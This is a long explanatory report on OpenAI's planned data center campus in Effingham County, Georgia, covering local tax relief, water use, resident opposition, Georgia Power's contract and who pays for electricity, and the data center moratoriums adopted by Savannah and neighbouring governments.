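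The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority (IDA) would fund this first cut from its sale of the site, not from the data center's taxes. The sale increased its funds by about $350 million, and the IDA planned to transfer up to $90 million to the county and schools over three years. It would also suspend its own two-mill tax. The IDA said this suspension would last as long as OpenAI's tax break, but its board will vote on it every year.

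In November, the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paid a total of $773 million for 1,440 acres, more than twice the figure the IDA had presented in August. That is about $537,000 an acre, compared with the roughly $12,000 an acre the IDA paid in 2006.

OpenAI's yearly payments could support a larger cut later. The IDA estimates that its two mills raise about $8.6 million, or $4.3 million per mill. Callanan forecasts that the county and schools together will receive $6 million in 2027, enough to replace 1.4 mills, and $66 million in 2032, enough to replace about 15 mills at today's tax base. A 40 percent cut would take about 13 mills. The county could therefore reach its target in the early 2030s, but only by spending nearly all of OpenAI's money on tax relief, including the schools' share, some of which Ford wants for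 staff and salaries. Limiting the cut to homeowners, as Project Zero would, lowers the cost.

Some neighbors said that no tax cut would make up for living beside the campus. In the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Land Sale Could Bring $38.6M in Effingham Tax Relief*, Jeanne Seaver said that her daughter had paid $480,000 for a house near the site and, since the announcement, had received an offer of less than $400,000. One low offer is weak evidence about the housing market, but a loss of more than $80,000 would exceed 100 years of tax savings at $720 a year.

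### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which they must constantly replace. OpenAI plans to use a closed loop, which the company compares to a car radiator. The same water circulates through sealed pipes, carrying heat from the servers to the outside. Filling the loop takes a large amount of water, but it needs very little afterwards. Fans or chillers still have to get rid of the heat, and they use electricity and make noise.

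OpenAI projects that its Effingham facility will use 30,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 100 homes, mostly for toilets, kitchens and maintenance. On announcement day, the company said it could not give a figure because it had not finished the design, but the number appeared in a state filing soon afterwards. A similar-sized OpenAI facility in Abilene took 8 million gallons to fill, according to the Journal-Constitution. Hyundai expects its electric vehicle plant in neighboring Bryan County to use that much every two days at full production.

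If the figure is right, the campus would use little water for its size, but its location still makes water a sensitive issue. The Current GA (2026) reported that the site lies in a "Red Zone" where the state has reduced permitted withdrawals from the Floridan aquifer, an underground source of drinking water, to keep salt water out. Callanan says OpenAI would use treated surface water instead. A planned county plant would treat 12 million gallons a day from the Savannah River, according to a presentation by Effingham County (2026), so even the initial fill would take less than one day's output. But the plant is not due to start until early 2030, and OpenAI wants to open its first phase in 2028, so the campus would have to rely on other supplies at first.

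The county can hold OpenAI to its design through a water and sewer agreement. Callanan said in the spring that any new development would need one and that the county would insist on a closed loop. Residents also raised risks that such an agreement might not cover. Kenny Lak, a Rincon attorney, told commissioners that the plans called for large batteries on permeable soil in an area where water seeps into the aquifer.

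### The open house and the opposition

OpenAI held its open house on July 23, with just over 24 hours' notice. Nearly 1,000 people came, about 300 of whom protested outside, according to The Current GA (2026). The Effingham Herald's *Hundreds Pack OpenAI Data Center Meeting in Effingham* reported more than 500 people inside and hundreds outside. Visitors passed through metal detectors into a room of information tables, where OpenAI's engineers and recruiters answered questions.

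The company called the event a chance for residents to "help shape" how the project would benefit the county, but McLear told a reporter there, "It's a done deal." People who wanted details often went from one table to another. Herndon referred them to OpenAI, while commissioners said the IDA had made the decision. The county had filed the first part of its DRI application the day before and left the sections on water, energy and the environment blank. Officials in Troup and Clayton counties, who filed for other data centers that week, had supplied much more information.

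Opposition crossed party lines in a heavily Republican county, and some of it came from people who liked AI. Chris Barber, who works in AI and lives within a few miles of the site, objected to the location and the secrecy and worried about his well. Other people came looking for work, including Nicholas Dowling, an AI consultant from Rincon who had already sent OpenAI his résumé and who praised the company for engaging with residents so early. A petition against the project had more than 7,000 signatures that evening and more than 10,000 by July 25.

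About a week after the announcement, some opponents began organizing as the Protect Effingham Alliance. It registered as a nonprofit on August 17 and soon had more than 100 members, many of whom had never been to a local government meeting, according to the Effingham Herald's *Protect Effingham Alliance Forms Amid OpenAI Data Center Concerns*. Its chairman, John Smith, lives in Belmont Glen, a neighborhood that borders the site. Members file records requests and explain project documents. They want independent studies of the economic and environmental effects, and legally enforceable agreements that contain OpenAI's promises. On August 29, Smith asked commissioners for an 18-month moratorium, though he acknowledged that it would not affect Project Camellia.

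Noise was a common worry, along with light and traffic. Officials who had visited Abilene said it was quieter than they had expected, and Callanan recalled that nobody there had to shout. Their visit is weak evidence of what people in Belmont Glen would hear at night, because it lasted one working day and part of the tour was of a data center that was not running.

On July 27, a resident of Guyton sent the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a civil rights complaint that focused on Blandford Elementary School, which had 941 pupils in 2025 and is less than a mile from the site. The *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2026) warned that a constant low hum from cooling fans could disturb children's sleep and learning, and that diesel backup generators would pollute the air around homes and playgrounds. It asked the EPA to investigate the county, seek a halt to permits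 until a full federal environmental study was complete, and make officials consider more isolated industrial land.

The health concerns deserve an answer, but the legal case looks weak. Title VI bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The complaint gives evidence about income but no figures on race. It notes that 51 percent of Blandford's pupils come from low-income households and that many nearby families moved to Effingham because they could not afford Savannah. The resident also accused the county of spending five years preparing the area for a data center while claiming to serve new housing, but offered no evidence of this. The land had been zoned for industry since 2006.

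## The Georgia Power contract and who pays for the electricity

OpenAI's tax deal mainly affects Effingham County, but the power supply for its campus could affect the bills of Georgia Power's 2.8 million customers. *Environmental groups sue over Georgia Power's energy expansion for data centers* (Rocha, 2026) reports that their rates had gone up six times since 2023. In July, OpenAI promised that "Georgia families will not subsidize this project" and that it would pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service it needs. Whether this proves true depends partly on a contract the public cannot read and partly on how the PSC sets rates after 2028.

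### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A regulated utility recovers what it spends on power plants and lines, plus a return for its investors, through rates that customers pay over decades. A very large new customer requires new plants and lines. If that customer's payments do not cover the cost, other customers or the utility's shareholders must make up the difference.

Other customers can pay more even if the new customer stays. When the PSC sets rates, it divides the cost of power plants among classes of customers, such as households and industry, according to each class's share of demand during the busiest hour of each month. In a joint letter with two other groups, the environmental group NRDC (2026) warned that this method could assign households roughly half the cost of new plants built for OpenAI.

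Georgia Power charges customers separately for fuel. A data center runs day and night, so the utility may have to use its more expensive plants more often, which raises the average price of fuel for everyone.

The largest risk is that power plants can outlast the contracts they are built to serve. A new gas plant may run for 45 years, while a data center's contract may last 15. If the customer leaves early or never arrives, someone still has to pay for the plant.

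In this example with invented numbers, a utility spends $300 million a year on a power plant and lines for one data center. Its 1 million households cover any shortfall and share any surplus.

| Outcome | Yearly payments from the data center or its replacements | Effect on each household |
|---|---|---|
| The data center pays more than its cost | $350 million | Saves $50 a year |
| It pays exactly its cost | $300 million | None |
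| It pays too little | $250 million | Pays $50 more a year |
| It leaves, and new customers take half the capacity | $150 million | Pays $150 more a year |

Georgia Power predicts the first outcome, while its critics worry most about the last, in which each household would pay an extra $12.50 a month for unused capacity.

### The 2025 rules for large customers

In January 2025 the PSC approved new rules for customers that need 100 MW or more, and added details in an April order. Georgia Power must use its discretion under these rules in a way "designed to protect existing customers from bearing any of the costs" of adding large customers.

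The main safeguard is a minimum bill. A large customer pays the normal rate or the minimum, whichever is higher, and the minimum is meant to recover the cost of the generation and transmission built to serve that customer. A data center that uses less power than it ordered still has to pay for the plants. Georgia Power can also demand collateral and require longer contracts.

The utility has a lot of freedom in setting these terms. Regulators elsewhere have been more specific. Virginia's approved collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, according to NRDC, with a reduction of up to 70 percent for customers with good credit. A campus the size of OpenAI's would have to post $4.8 billion, or $1.4 billion with the full reduction. NRDC and its allies wanted Georgia to require contracts of at least 20 years, minimum bills based on at least 80 percent of the power a customer orders, and collateral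 in cash or bank letters of credit.

Georgia Power must give each contract to the PSC's staff at least 30 days before signing it. Staff can object if the terms do not adequately protect existing customers, but if they don't object, the contract counts as approved. Even after an objection, the contract takes effect unless the elected commissioners act within another 30 days, so they never have to vote on it.

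Some of the early contracts were weaker than the PSC's order suggested. According to the April order, a customer that left early would owe the minimum bill for the rest of its term. But Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface (2025), two nonprofit groups, pointed to testimony that customers could leave by giving two years' notice and then paying the minimum bill for two more years. On a 15-year contract, more than a decade of bills could go unpaid. Commissioner Peter Hubbard, a Democrat, was probably referring to this when he said in June 2026 that loopholes let a company make only four years of payments instead of 15 (The Current GA, *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract*, 2026).

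The two groups also found that Georgia Power had amended older contracts without telling PSC staff. One customer appeared to have raised its peak demand from 120 to 180 MW without coming under the new rules.

### The 10 GW expansion and the lawsuit

In its 2022 long-term plan, Georgia Power expected no significant growth from data centers. By February 2025, it was forecasting that its winter peak demand would rise from 16,236 MW to 25,590 MW in seven years. On December 19, 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) voted 5–0 to let the utility add 9,885 MW, mostly for data centers and other large customers. The PSC's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* lists 7,065 MW that Georgia Power will own, including 3,692 MW from five gas units and the remainder from batteries, some of them paired with solar panels. The utility will buy the rest of the 9,885 MW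 from other companies.

In November, the PSC's own staff testified that most of the new generation was speculative because data centers had not signed contracts for it. The staff accepted the whole package on December 10, after Georgia Power agreed to guarantee a minimum level of revenue from large customers for 2029 through 2031. If the data centers did not come, the company would cover the shortfall.

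The commission argued that this gave it enough protection. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) claimed that if contracts failed to appear, commissioners would have "ample time to alter or reverse certification" of the projects. This looks optimistic, because state law allows the commission to exclude certified construction costs from rates only for reasons such as fraud, concealment or imprudence. The commission's staff had warned that certification would leave its power to disallow costs "severely constrained". The guarantee also lasts three years, a small part of a gas plant's life.

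Critics often put the cost of the expansion at $50 billion to $60 billion, a PSC staff estimate of what Georgia Power would collect over several decades for the 7,065 MW it will own. Data centers would pay part of that if they arrive as planned, so the cost to households should be much lower. Cheaper borrowing may also reduce costs. In February 2026 the federal government awarded Georgia Power and its sister company Alabama Power $26.5 billion in loans at below-market interest rates, according to AJC's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026).

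Environmental groups asked the PSC to reconsider its vote, and it refused on February 18, as AJC's *Georgia regulators won't revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026) reported. On March 25 they sued the PSC in Fulton County Superior Court. The Southern Environmental Law Center filed the suit on behalf of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and two churches, and the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy joined it.

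The PSC can certify a power plant only if it finds that the plant is needed, and the groups argue that Georgia Power never proved a need. In particular, they claim that 757 MW of the expansion exceeded even the utility's own demand forecast. They asked the court to reverse the order, make the PSC reweigh the evidence, and decertify at least those 757 MW. That is about 8 percent of the total, roughly the output of a new gas unit at Plant McIntosh, near Savannah. The AJC reported that experts have testified this unit may be the most expensive gas unit proposed anywhere in the country.

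It was unclear in March when the court would rule. The certification was evidently still in effect on August 26, when PSC staff and Georgia Power based a new promise about bills on it.

By then the argument that the demand was speculative had weakened. *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in July 2026, executives at Georgia Power's parent company said customers had already claimed more than all the new capacity. OpenAI's contract alone equals almost a third of that capacity. But a contract does not guarantee that a customer will use the power. PSC staff had found that large customers, including those with contracts, were using less than Georgia Power forecast. Now that there is less risk of no customers coming, it matters more what happens if they use less than expected or leave early.

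### Georgia Power's case for lower bills

Georgia Power argues that large customers will reduce everyone's bills by sharing the utility's fixed costs, such as power lines and existing plants. "Data centers are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less," said Kim Greene, the company's chief executive, in AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). This is true as long as each data center pays more than the costs it adds.

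In December, Georgia Power promised $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on the typical household's bill from 2029 through 2031. In August, it raised this to $15 a month, or $180 a year. It projected about $950 million a year in additional revenue from large-load contracts, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

The promise takes effect when the PSC next sets base rates, which it has frozen through 2028. Georgia Power will then have to assume that it receives at least a set amount of revenue from large customers. Assuming more revenue from them reduces the amount it can request from other customers.

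Downward pressure means lower rates than there would otherwise have been, so bills can still rise. If other costs added $20 a month to a household's bill, the bill would rise by $5 instead of $20. The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) gives storm damage and fuel as examples of costs that could exceed the savings. The typical household in these figures uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, and many use far more in summer.

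The $15 also depends on the approval of enough large contracts to cover the capacity certified in December 2025. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, said the benefits rested on "theoretical assumptions".

### The OpenAI contract

Georgia Power gave the PSC a 100-page draft of the OpenAI contract on July 15, a week before the public heard of the campus. The utility will supply the campus in phases, reaching the full 3,200 MW by 2032. At that level, the campus will be the largest electricity user in the state.

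When the grid is under strain, Georgia Power can cut OpenAI's demand by up to 1,000 MW, from about the output of three Vogtle reactors to about that of two. This matters for bills because a utility must have enough plants to meet demand in its busiest hours, and it needs fewer plants if a customer can use less power in those hours. Georgia Power (2026) described the arrangement as a 25-year agreement that would let it invest in fewer new plants. It did not say how often or for how long it could cut OpenAI's power.

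Georgia Power claims the entire contract as a trade secret, so the public version is completely blacked out. Jeff Beauvais, of the coastal conservation group One Hundred Miles, told the PSC that the claim "strains credulity" when the location and peak demand were already public.

Commissioners complained about the process too. Hubbard asked staff to object until the contract had enough financial protection. Alicia Johnson, the other Democrat on the five-member commission, said the commissioners themselves needed to understand the contract. On August 13, a day before the deadline, the PSC's director of utilities, Tom Bond, told commissioners that staff would object unless Georgia Power agreed to changes. According to *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026), it would have been the first objection under the 2025 rules. Georgia Power then agreed to treat July 27 as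 the filing date, which moved the deadline to August 26 (The Current GA, 2026).

The new deadline fell a day before the commissioners' next meeting. In The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026), Patty Durand, a critic of the PSC's Republican majority, asked why Georgia Power was so keen to leave the commissioners out.

On the afternoon of August 26, about an hour before the deadline, PSC staff and Georgia Power filed a joint letter, Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). In it, staff stated that they did not object to the contract, and Georgia Power made several new commitments besides the $15 a month:

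- If a data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 MW to cover the resulting shortfall.
- It will tell the PSC within 15 days of receiving notice that a large customer is leaving.
- It will publish a report on its data center customers twice a year and a summary of each new contract when it files one. The OpenAI summary was due within 10 days.

Some news reports said that Georgia Power signed the deal on August 27, and others said that regulators approved it. PSC records show that staff cleared the contract on August 26, and because they had not objected, the rules treated it as approved that day. On August 27, Haswell (2026), Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs, filed the "fully executed" contract, for 3,210 MW. The commissioners met that day and heard Bond explain the new protections, but they did not vote on the contract, so regulators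 approved it only in the sense that staff let it go through. Haswell's letter gives no signing date but is consistent with WSB-TV's report that the contract was signed on August 27.

Commissioners from both parties welcomed the result. Chairman Jason Shaw, a Republican, said the contract had some of the country's strongest protections for households, and Johnson called the protections "meaningful". Winckler reported in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* that Hannah Baker of the Sierra Club said commissioners should have a say in future contracts. NRDC and its allies had proposed requiring a vote on any contract above a certain size, such as 500 MW.

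### What "the full cost" covers

OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of the new plants and lines needed to serve its campus, and the minimum bill is designed to collect that money even if OpenAI uses less power than it ordered. In the August letter, Georgia Power also promised not to pass the loss on to households and small businesses if OpenAI leaves early and its exit payments are too small. This is a substantial improvement on the weakest part of the earlier contracts, but the wording leaves several gaps.

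The letter defines a shortfall relative to the costs Georgia Power forecast when it set the minimum bills. If a plant costs more to build than expected, the extra cost does not count toward the shortfall. Under the December agreement, Georgia Power can ask for higher construction costs once a project is within six months of its expected completion.

The calculation also combines all data centers with contracts under the new rules. Suppose OpenAI paid $80 million less than its costs while other data centers paid $100 million more than theirs. The official shortfall would be zero. Households would not pay for the gap directly, but they would lose $80 million that could have lowered their bills.

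There is also a dispute over which costs count. The PSC's 2025 order refers to "any of the costs" of adding large customers, but Georgia Power interprets this as only the *incremental* costs, those a new customer adds. On that reading, OpenAI could meet its obligation without helping to pay for existing plants and lines. Fuel is another gap. PSC staff confirmed at the December hearing that the large-customer contracts did not account for the risk of higher fuel costs, and the August letter does not mention fuel. OpenAI's contract may address that risk, but outsiders cannot check.

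The promise about early exits lasts only until the contract's original term would have ended. Even if that term is 25 years, the same as the agreement to cut power at busy times, a 45-year gas plant would have 20 years left. John Wilson, an expert witness for NRDC and its allies, warned in 2025 that future customers could bear the remaining costs if a data center did not renew and nobody replaced it.

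OpenAI was therefore too confident when it wrote that PSC rules mean its costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers". The rules require Georgia Power to design contracts that protect other customers, but future commissioners will decide how to divide any costs those contracts fail to recover. The August letter explicitly leaves some of these decisions to them and allows Georgia Power or the staff to seek changes if new laws disrupt the agreement. Hubbard said he would hold the company to its guarantee, but "it will require three votes to do that".

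Georgia Power is due to file its next base rate case on July 1, 2028, the year the first phase of the campus is supposed to open. The PSC will then have to examine what it costs to serve large customers, almost two years after OpenAI's contract took effect.

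## Savannah and the coast pause large data centers

On August 27, 2026, the day after PSC staff cleared OpenAI's power contract, the Savannah City Council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for large data centers for 155 days. The City of Savannah's *City Council Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) scheduled the public hearing and both readings of the ordinance for the same afternoon and included a request that speakers keep to two minutes.

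Mayor Van Johnson argued that Savannah should write its own rules before developers and the market decided for it, according to The Current GA (2026). He wanted the city to work out how large data centers would affect its electrical grid, water, land use, neighborhoods and taxpayers, and whether the economic benefits were worth the long-term effects.

Savannah's zoning code had no category for data centers. City staff would have had to decide case by case which existing category each proposal fit, as Direct Message News' *Savannah, Georgia just froze new data-center development at 10 megawatts or more* (2026) explained. At a Democratic convention on August 1, Johnson had suggested making data centers a "special use", so that every proposal would go to the planning commission and the council.

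Officials differed on how much interest developers had shown. Trip Tollison of the Savannah Economic Development Authority told Van Brimmer before the vote that no large-scale developer had come forward, although smaller operators had looked at empty buildings. The city's press office told Georgia Public Broadcasting that the developer of a larger data center had approached the city. The company may have gone straight to City Hall, or the two offices may have meant different things by "large". Nobody had formally applied to build a large data center, but the city had accepted a permit for one of less than 25,000 square feet, and another small one was pending.

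Savannah has plenty of places to put data centers. Van Brimmer lists several million square feet of vacant warehouse space, a paper mill that closed in 2025 and a 226-acre industrial site that once held a chemical plant. The pressure grew on August 12, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when officials unveiled a feasibility study for a data center in Jesup, a town about 90 minutes from Savannah. Jesup's mayor said the project was not final.

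### What the ordinance stops

The ordinance that the City of Savannah put before the council bars new data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more, and expansions that would bring an existing data center up to that level. It also bars converting a warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more, occupied or vacant, into a data center of any electrical capacity.

The ordinance applies the 200,000-square-foot limit only to existing buildings, although Direct Message News described it as also covering new construction. A developer could therefore still build a new 300,000-square-foot data center designed for 9 MW, or put a 9 MW data center in an existing 150,000-square-foot warehouse.

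Power is a better test of a data center's effects than floor area. At the density OpenAI plans for Effingham, 10 MW of servers and cooling would fit in less than 14,000 square feet but draw as much electricity as a small town. The ordinance uses the capacity listed in a project's design documents or utility service application, so the city can apply the test before construction starts.

During the pause, city employees may not accept, process or approve applications for projects it covers. This applies to rezonings, special permits, variances, site plans, and grading and building permits, so developers cannot complete the early steps while they wait.

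The limit on conversions is stricter because the city also worries that losing large buildings to data centers could make it harder for Savannah to attract a range of industrial employers. In the ordinance's preamble, the city cites this risk and developers' growing interest in such conversions. It also questions whether the buildings' structures and fire suppression systems could handle the heavier electrical and mechanical loads.

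Some of the preamble's other claims are weaker. Its statement that large data centers often need millions of gallons of water a day can be true of centers that cool their servers by evaporating water, but OpenAI projects only 30,000 gallons a day for a campus 320 times the size of Savannah's threshold. The preamble also mentions infrastructure assessments and utility reports as evidence for the pause, but the only attachment to the agenda item, City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development* (2026), was the ordinance itself, which orders staff to study the same infrastructure. It is easier to justify a five-month pause on thin evidence than permanent limits, which will need the study's results.

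### Splitting a project into smaller pieces

A 10 MW threshold gives developers an obvious reason to propose several smaller data centers. Suppose a company wants 12 MW and applies for two 6 MW buildings on neighboring lots, each in the name of a different subsidiary. Neither building reaches 10 MW. But the city must add their capacities together if any one of these is true:

- The lots are within 1,000 feet of each other.
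- The buildings share infrastructure, such as a substation, cooling system or fiber connection.
- The same people or companies own or control both. A 25 percent stake is enough, as is a joint venture or shared management.

The company's two buildings count as one 12 MW data center, so neither can go ahead. Moving them a mile apart would not help if the company still owned both. Building one now and adding the other 6 MW later would not work either, because the expansion would bring the total to 12 MW.

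If the company sold one site to an independent developer, and the sites were a mile apart and had separate infrastructure, both could normally proceed. The city manager could still treat them as one project after considering, among other things, whether the developers had planned, marketed or financed them together.

The distance rule may cover more projects than the council intended. Read literally, it would combine two 6 MW data centers 900 feet apart even if their owners were unrelated. Another part of the ordinance makes distance one of several factors for the city manager to weigh, which suggests a more flexible approach. A developer who disagrees with the city manager's decision has 30 days to appeal to the council.

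### Pending applications and exceptions

The city will hold any pending application and preserve its filing date. The ordinance does not specify whether the old or new rules will apply when staff resume their review. An applicant who filed early would have good reason to argue for the old rules.

A project can be exempted from the pause if its developer has vested rights, the legal protection that comes from relying on existing approvals. The developer must have obtained a building permit and spent substantial money because of it before the pause began. If the project converts an occupied building, a binding contract can replace the permit. Developers had 30 days to file a claim, or until September 26 if Johnson signed the ordinance on the day of the vote.

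The city manager can also grant exceptions, but an applicant must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the project meets every requirement. The applicant needs binding, financially secured commitments to offset all the project's effects on water, sewers, drainage, power and roads. The project must comply with existing noise, environmental and land use rules, and must not harm public health, safety or welfare. An engineer must certify that any building the applicant wants to convert is suitable.

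Even a project that passed all of this would have to wait unless the pause left its owner with no economically viable use for the property. Few owners could show that, since a warehouse owner, for example, could still store goods or rent the space to a manufacturer. Warnock's proposal was less strict because a project that met his five conditions could go ahead.

The exception is probably mainly meant to protect Savannah in court. If a rule leaves land with no economic use, a court may treat the rule as a "taking" for which the government must compensate the owner. Allowing exceptions in those cases reduces the risk that a judge will strike down the pause or make the city pay.

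### When the pause ends

The 155-day pause began when the ordinance took effect, which required adoption by the council and the mayor's signature. The copy on the agenda is unsigned. If Mayor Johnson signed it on August 27 and that day counts as the first, the pause runs through January 28, 2027.

The council can extend the pause once, by up to 60 days, if it finds that staff have not finished their study and that the city still needs the protection. A full extension would move the last day to March 29, 2027, for a maximum of 215 days. A later signature would push back both dates, and any time during which a court blocked the ordinance would not count toward the pause. Otherwise the pause expires automatically.

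In that time, staff must assess whether the city's water, sewer, drainage, electrical and road systems can support large data centers, and how such projects would affect jobs, tax revenue and property values. They must also propose zoning categories, standards for noise, lighting, water use and setbacks, rules for converted buildings, and any changes to the city's comprehensive plan.

In its guide *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, recommends a pause of at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part. Savannah's initial pause is 25 days shorter, but an extension could take it past 180 days.

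Statesboro, a smaller city about an hour northwest of Savannah, took less time to write its data center rules. Council members told staff to start drafting them on February 17 and adopted them on June 2, 105 days later. But Statesboro officials had a head start, having toured three data centers near Atlanta in January, and the city did not attempt as broad a study as Savannah's.

### Why the ordinance does not regulate electricity

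Savannah's ordinance measures data centers in megawatts but expressly avoids regulating how anyone generates, transmits or distributes power. State law can override a local rule that intrudes on the PSC's regulation of utilities. The preamble cites the Georgia case *City of Buford v. Georgia Power Co.* as the source of this concern.

The city uses megawatts only to decide which land use applications to stop. Georgia Power can still build plants, sign contracts and serve existing customers in Savannah. If the ordinance had barred the utility from supplying a data center, or set the terms for doing so, it would have been much easier to challenge.

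The city therefore still has no say over who pays for new power plants. Shari Barr, a Statesboro councilwoman, opposed her own city's data center rules partly out of concern that Statesboro would have no influence over what Georgia Power charged because of data centers, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*.

### Pauses and bans in other coastal communities

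Several of Savannah's neighbors had acted before the OpenAI campus was announced. Bulloch County, which borders Effingham, adopted a 90-day moratorium on February 17, according to mjbommar's tracker. In April, leaders in Bulloch, Bryan, Effingham and Liberty counties told the Statesboro Herald that they had received no formal proposals, though early discussions were under way.

Bulloch commissioners extended their moratorium after a hearing on May 5. Georgia CEO's *Bulloch County Extends Data Center Moratorium as Leaders Consider Zoning Changes* (2026) reported that one resident's biggest fear was that the county would approve data centers despite public outcry. By June the county was considering a permanent ban.

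Garden City, an industrial city next to Savannah, followed on June 15 with a six-month moratorium. It is broader than Savannah's because it has no minimum size and explicitly covers AI processing and cryptocurrency mining. It exempts existing data centers, complete applications already submitted, and server rooms inside ordinary businesses, schools and government buildings, according to Curl in *Garden City imposes data center moratorium*.

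In neighboring Port Wentworth, residents were going door to door that month with a petition to pause data centers. They had about 300 signatures and wanted at least 2,000, according to *Residents seek pause on data centers* (Ambus, 2026). The city already used moratoriums to manage growth. On June 18 its council extended one on rezoning land for housing, after the population grew by more than 18 percent in a year.

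Bloomingdale, a small city west of Savannah, and Camden County, on the Florida border, had also adopted pauses by late August. Camden's was for six months, according to The Current GA.

Chatham County, which surrounds Savannah, acted two weeks after the city. Commissioner Dean Kicklighter had proposed a 12-month pause, but the county commission approved one of 155 days. Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026), citing The Current GA, dates the vote to September 11. A 155-day pause from that date would end on February 12, consistent with Kicklighter's statement that it would expire in February 2027. The county copied Savannah's 10 MW threshold and also restricted warehouse conversions.

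Liberty County, southwest of Savannah, approved a 120-day pause in October even though no data center was under way there, according to the Coastal Courier's *County approves 120-day moratorium on data centers* (2026).

| Place | Adopted | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulloch County | February 17, 2026 | 90 days, extended in May | Data centers outside city limits |
| Statesboro | June 2, 2026 | Permanent | Bans the largest data centers; others need a special permit |
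| Garden City | June 15, 2026 | Six months | New data centers of any size |
| Bloomingdale | By late August 2026 | Temporary | Data centers |
| Camden County | By late August 2026 | Six months | Data centers |
| Savannah | August 27, 2026 | 155 days, plus up to 60 | 10 MW or more; conversions of buildings of 200,000 square feet or more |
| Chatham County | September 11, 2026 | 155 days | 10 MW or more and warehouse conversions, outside city limits |
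| Liberty County | October 2026 | 120 days | All data center permits and applications |
| Richmond Hill | Already in force by August 2026 | Permanent | Prohibits data centers |

A county's pause does not apply inside its cities, so a developer shut out of unincorporated Chatham County could still apply in any city there that had not adopted its own pause. The pauses also end at different times, and Garden City's was due to expire in mid-December, about six weeks before Savannah's. Unless the governments extend their pauses or write permanent rules before then, a developer can apply wherever a pause lapses first.

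### Why none of these could stop the Effingham project

Each city or county can regulate land only within its own boundaries. OpenAI's site is in Effingham County, so Savannah's council cannot regulate it. Neither can Bulloch County or Chatham County, though both border Effingham.

The pauses also came late. Effingham's code already allowed data centers by right, and its development authority had approved OpenAI's tax terms five weeks before Savannah voted. Even a moratorium in Effingham, which some residents were seeking, was unlikely to affect a project that far along.

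The project will still affect Savannah. The campus is about a 30-minute drive from downtown, and any change it causes in Georgia Power's rates will extend well beyond Effingham. But OpenAI's payments in lieu of taxes will go to Effingham's government and schools. Savannah can comment when regional planners review the project, but that review is only advisory.

Savannah could avoid the same situation by adopting Johnson's special use proposal. Its residents would then get a council vote on each project and the hearing that people in Effingham never had.

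### What should follow a pause

Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles called the pauses an important step but told Van Brimmer that governments "must use moratoriums to craft strong, community-centered laws". If Savannah's council adopts no new rules before its moratorium expires, staff will resume work on any held applications under a code that still has no category for data centers, and the city will have gained no new control over what developers build.

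A delay can help on its own, because it gives residents time to organize and the developer may lose interest. But a developer with a good site can wait five months. OpenAI spent nine months negotiating in Effingham and does not expect to open its first phase until 2028.

Some places have used a pause to prepare a ban. The AI Now Institute cites Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500. Bulloch County was considering doing the same.

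Statesboro regulated data centers instead of pausing them. Its planning commission had recommended allowing "hyperscale" campuses of up to 200 acres, but the council banned them and capped sites at 50 acres. Smaller data centers need a special permit, which the council can grant only after a public hearing. Developers must also plan for the building's eventual shutdown and show that the project would benefit the local economy. Noise at nearby homes and schools cannot exceed about 50 decibels, or the existing background level if that is higher, and operators can test backup generators only on weekdays, for an hour at a time.

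Statesboro's acreage cap does not limit electricity use. On August 18 the council approved a rezoning for a two-story data center of about 230,000 square feet on almost 27 acres, well under the cap. If the developer, 4AM Development, installed equipment as densely as OpenAI plans to, the building could draw about 167 MW. The actual figure may be far lower, but Statesboro's cap would allow a data center that drew that much, while Savannah's pause would stop any new one that reached 10 MW.

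At the June hearing, business owner Noel Burnsed asked why the city was considering data center rules if nobody was "knocking at your door", the Statesboro Herald reported. Mayor Jonathan McCollar replied that he liked to "look at things down the road". The council voted on 4AM's request 11 weeks later. That suggests McCollar was right to prepare, although opponents could reply that the new rules had made Statesboro more attractive to data centers.

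About 100 people protested outside City Hall before the August vote. The council split evenly, and McCollar broke the tie in favor of the rezoning, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). Residents had a public debate, which people in Effingham were denied.

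## Warnock's visit and statement of August 28, 2026

Warnock went to Guyton the day after Savannah's vote and called for a much broader pause than any city or county could adopt. This was a new position for him. He had taken three steps on data centers since November 2025, all through federal agencies or the federal budget, and none would have stopped a project.

### His earlier requests in Washington

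Warnock's first concern was the effect of data centers on electricity bills. On November 13, 2025, he joined Edward Markey of Massachusetts and five other senators in writing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines. In the letter, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, the senators warned that utilities were spending billions to serve data centers that might never open, and passing the cost on to customers. They argued that a guaranteed return of around 11 percent gave utilities an obvious reason to build too much. They asked FERC to reject plans that would spread the cost of power lines for data centers across a whole region, and to investigate how grid operators divide such costs.

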